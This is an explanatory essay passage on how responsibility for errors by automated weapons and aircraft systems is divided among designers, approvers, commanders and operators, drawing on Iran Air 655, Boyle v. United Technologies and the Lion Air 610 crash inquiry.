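The responsibility gap is hardest to avoid when nobody wrote down who decided what. With a good record, an inquiry can ask each person about their own decision:

| Role | Decision | When this person should answer for an error |
|---|---|---|
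| Designer | How the system detects, classifies and acts | It broke its specification because of careless work, or the maker hid a known limit |
| Approver | Whether the evidence justifies a particular use | They accepted missing or contrary evidence, or failed to pass on a limit |
| Commander | Mode, settings, area and duration | They ignored a limit they knew or should have known, or left a rule active after conditions changed |
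| Operator | Individual actions within the settings | They had the time, information and authority to prevent the error and did not |

Suppose a gun shoots down an allied jet near an airfield. Tests had shown that the gun misidentifies 1 in 100 friendly aircraft, so the approver had approved it only for use on the open sea. If the captain knew about this restriction and used automatic mode anyway, the captain is mainly responsible. If the certificate did not mention the restriction, the approver is mainly responsible. The operator is hardly to blame if the gun fired within two seconds. Several people can each be fully responsible for their own part, so finding one person at fault does not justify ending the investigation.

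The law does not follow this table closely. A war crime normally requires intent or something near it, so an honest mistake with a weapon rarely leads to a conviction. The state is responsible for what its forces do, but its courts may refuse to hear the victims' claims. American courts dismissed a suit by relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 against the government and companies that built the Aegis system. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

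Approval can also protect a manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. The warning condition encourages suppliers to disclose problems. But the ruling also moves responsibility to approvers, whom victims usually cannot sue, so accountability depends more on discipline within the government.

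### Where the blame fell for Lion Air Flight 610

The first 737 MAX crash shows how an inquiry can divide responsibility for an automatic system. In its final report of October 2019, Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors, which together involved almost everyone who had dealt with the aircraft.

The factors in the 2018 Lion Air crash included Boeing's reliance on one sensor and on quick corrections by the pilots. The American regulator had approved the design. The sensor that failed read about 21 degrees too high. A workshop in Florida had repaired it, and the airline's engineers could not show that they had tested it properly after installing it. The pilots did not work together well in the emergency.

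Another crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and stopped it with the cut-out switches. They reported some of the warnings in writing, but not that the control column had shaken for most of the flight to warn of a stall, or that they had used the switches. The engineers therefore did not know how serious the problem was. The airline flew the aircraft again the next morning, and it crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

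The penalties addressed only a few of the causes. The regulator revoked the workshop's certificate. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including about $1.8 billion in compensation for airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the regulator. A jury acquitted the only individual who stood trial, a former chief technical pilot. No official who approved the aircraft faced charges. By contrast, the Navy's inquiry into the Gettysburg held the captain responsible, although the ship's equipment had known faults.

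Air accident investigators write their reports to prevent further accidents and leave punishment to others. The American military also usually keeps a confidential safety investigation separate from the one that can lead to discipline. People admit mistakes more readily when what they say cannot be used against them, and operators of machine-speed systems need those admissions to correct settings before the next event. But safety investigations do not lead to punishment, so a second inquiry has to examine the people who designed and approved the system as thoroughly as the crew.
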